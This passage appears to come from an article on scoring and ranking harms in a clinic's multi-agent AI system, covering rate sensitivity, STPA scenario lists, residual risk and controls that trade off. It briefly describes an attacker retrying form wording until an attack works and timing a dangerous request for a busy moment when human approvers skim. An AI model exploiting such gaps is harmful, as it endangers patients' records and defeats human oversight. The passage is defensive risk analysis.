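The monthly score is the rate multiplied by the number of runs and the severity. The number of runs matters because a path to harm may be open in only some of them. If the clinic had applied the coordination rate to all 3,000 runs, the coordination harm would have scored 180 and ranked first.

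The owner has to be someone who can make the change. The appointments office could tell its scheduling agent to respect every hold, but it can't tell the billing agent when to place one. If the table named only the appointments office, the agents might go on losing slots even after that office had officially dealt with the problem.

The clinic could add a column for a thief to the same table. The records at risk would be the same and the path partly the same, but the clinic would have to fill in the rate differently. If an attack works once in 500 attempts, a persistent thief can send 500 forms and then keep using the wording that worked.

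### When a rate is wrong by a factor of ten

The rate for the false allergy, listed last in the table, is the hardest to know. If the other two rates are right, a tenfold error in this one changes the result as follows.

| Actual rate of the false allergy | Monthly score | Rank among the three harms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 3 | Last |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30 | Last |
| 1 in 1,000 | 300 | First |

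The ranking changes well before the rate is ten times higher. The false allergy overtakes the coordination failure at 1 in 5,000 and the disclosure at 1 in 2,500. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 2,500 with 95% confidence would take about 7,500 clean runs, or two and a half months of the clinic's cases. If all three rates could be ten times too high or too low, any order would be possible, because the scores would range from 12 to 1,200 for the disclosure, from 6 to 600 for the coordination failure, and from 3 to 300 for the false allergy.

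The table is still useful, because the clinic doesn't always need to know which of the three rates is right. A required field stating whose allergy it is costs almost nothing, so the clinic should add it at any of them. Measuring the rate first makes sense for an expensive control, such as having a nurse check every summary, which might be worth the money at 1 in 1,000 but not at 1 in 100,000.

Ten short delays and a 30% chance of a serious medication error both score 30 points, but a clinic may reasonably refuse to treat them as equal. It could borrow from Boston and colleagues and send every critical case to a person, however rare such cases are. A flawed update to the agents' shared model could also raise all three rates at once, and NIST advises organisations to assess risks together when they could occur at the same time.

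### Long lists and guessed rates

The most obvious drawback of covering harm without an attacker is the number of unsafe actions and scenarios to review. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a small system with five components and 20 control actions could produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios that lead to a loss. If the clinic's four agents had 15 control actions, the same proportions would give 60 unsafe control actions and 240 scenarios. Reviewing the scenarios alone would take 40 hours at ten minutes each, and the clinic would have to revisit many of them whenever an agent gained a new tool.

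Language models can write much of the list. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* found them effective at working through the checklist of unsafe actions. But they can easily produce more entries than anyone can read. Nguyen and colleagues' AI-assisted search yielded about 1,700 possible threats, which they reduced to 193. If the clinic uses its agents' own model for the analysis, the model may also miss the same problems there that it misses when running the agents. A person should probably start with the losses and drop any scenario that doesn't lead to one of them.

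Guessed rates are harder to deal with. NIST advises using historical evidence, but a two-month-old system has little of it, and a model update may make old data useless. Rabanser and colleagues recommend retesting at regular intervals, since they found that newer models weren't always more reliable. They also recommend repeating each task, because two models that fail equally often can fail in different ways. If the notes agent always mishandles relatives' allergies, the clinic can send those cases to a person, but it won't know which cases to send if the agent fails on different ones each time.

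The risk that remains after adding controls is also hard to estimate. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) gives a way to calculate it for a single failure path, but states that the result doesn't yet cover overlapping controls in multi-agent systems. Two checks that rely on the same model may miss the same cases, as two reviewers can, so the clinic can't just multiply their error rates to estimate how often both will fail.

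### Controls that make another harm worse

A control can reduce one harm and increase another. Detailed logs help the clinic trace a propagated error, but they also store private data in one more place. Asking a person to approve every action may prevent some honest mistakes, but Doshi and colleagues point out that people who get too many requests start approving them out of habit. Nguyen and colleagues add that an attacker could send a dangerous request at a busy time, when nobody is reading closely.

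Even simple rules can conflict. Doshi and colleagues suggest that a cautious developer could stop the calendar agent from leaking private events by blocking it from sending email once it has read the calendar. But the agent has to read the calendar to find a clash, so the block would also stop it from sending the notices the other rule requires. They also suggest a less drastic option: hiding unrelated events from the agent before it writes the email.

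The clinic's hardest choice is probably how much the agents should share. If they explained every hold and booking in the shared notes, they might prevent 80% of the coordination failures but double the disclosures. With the invented numbers in the table, the coordination score would fall from 60 to 12 and the disclosure score would rise from 120 to 240, leaving the clinic worse off by 72 points a month. If disclosures were ten times rarer, their score would start at 12. The same change would then lower the coordination score by 48 and raise the disclosure score by only 12, so it would be worth making.

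A team that looked only at coordination would approve the open notes in both cases, and one that looked only at privacy would reject them in both. With both harms in one model, the clinic can also look for a better option, such as having the billing agent send the scheduling agent a single field that reads "insurance pending" or "insurance confirmed". If that prevented 60% of the coordination failures and disclosed nothing new, it would save 36 points a month whatever the true disclosure rate.
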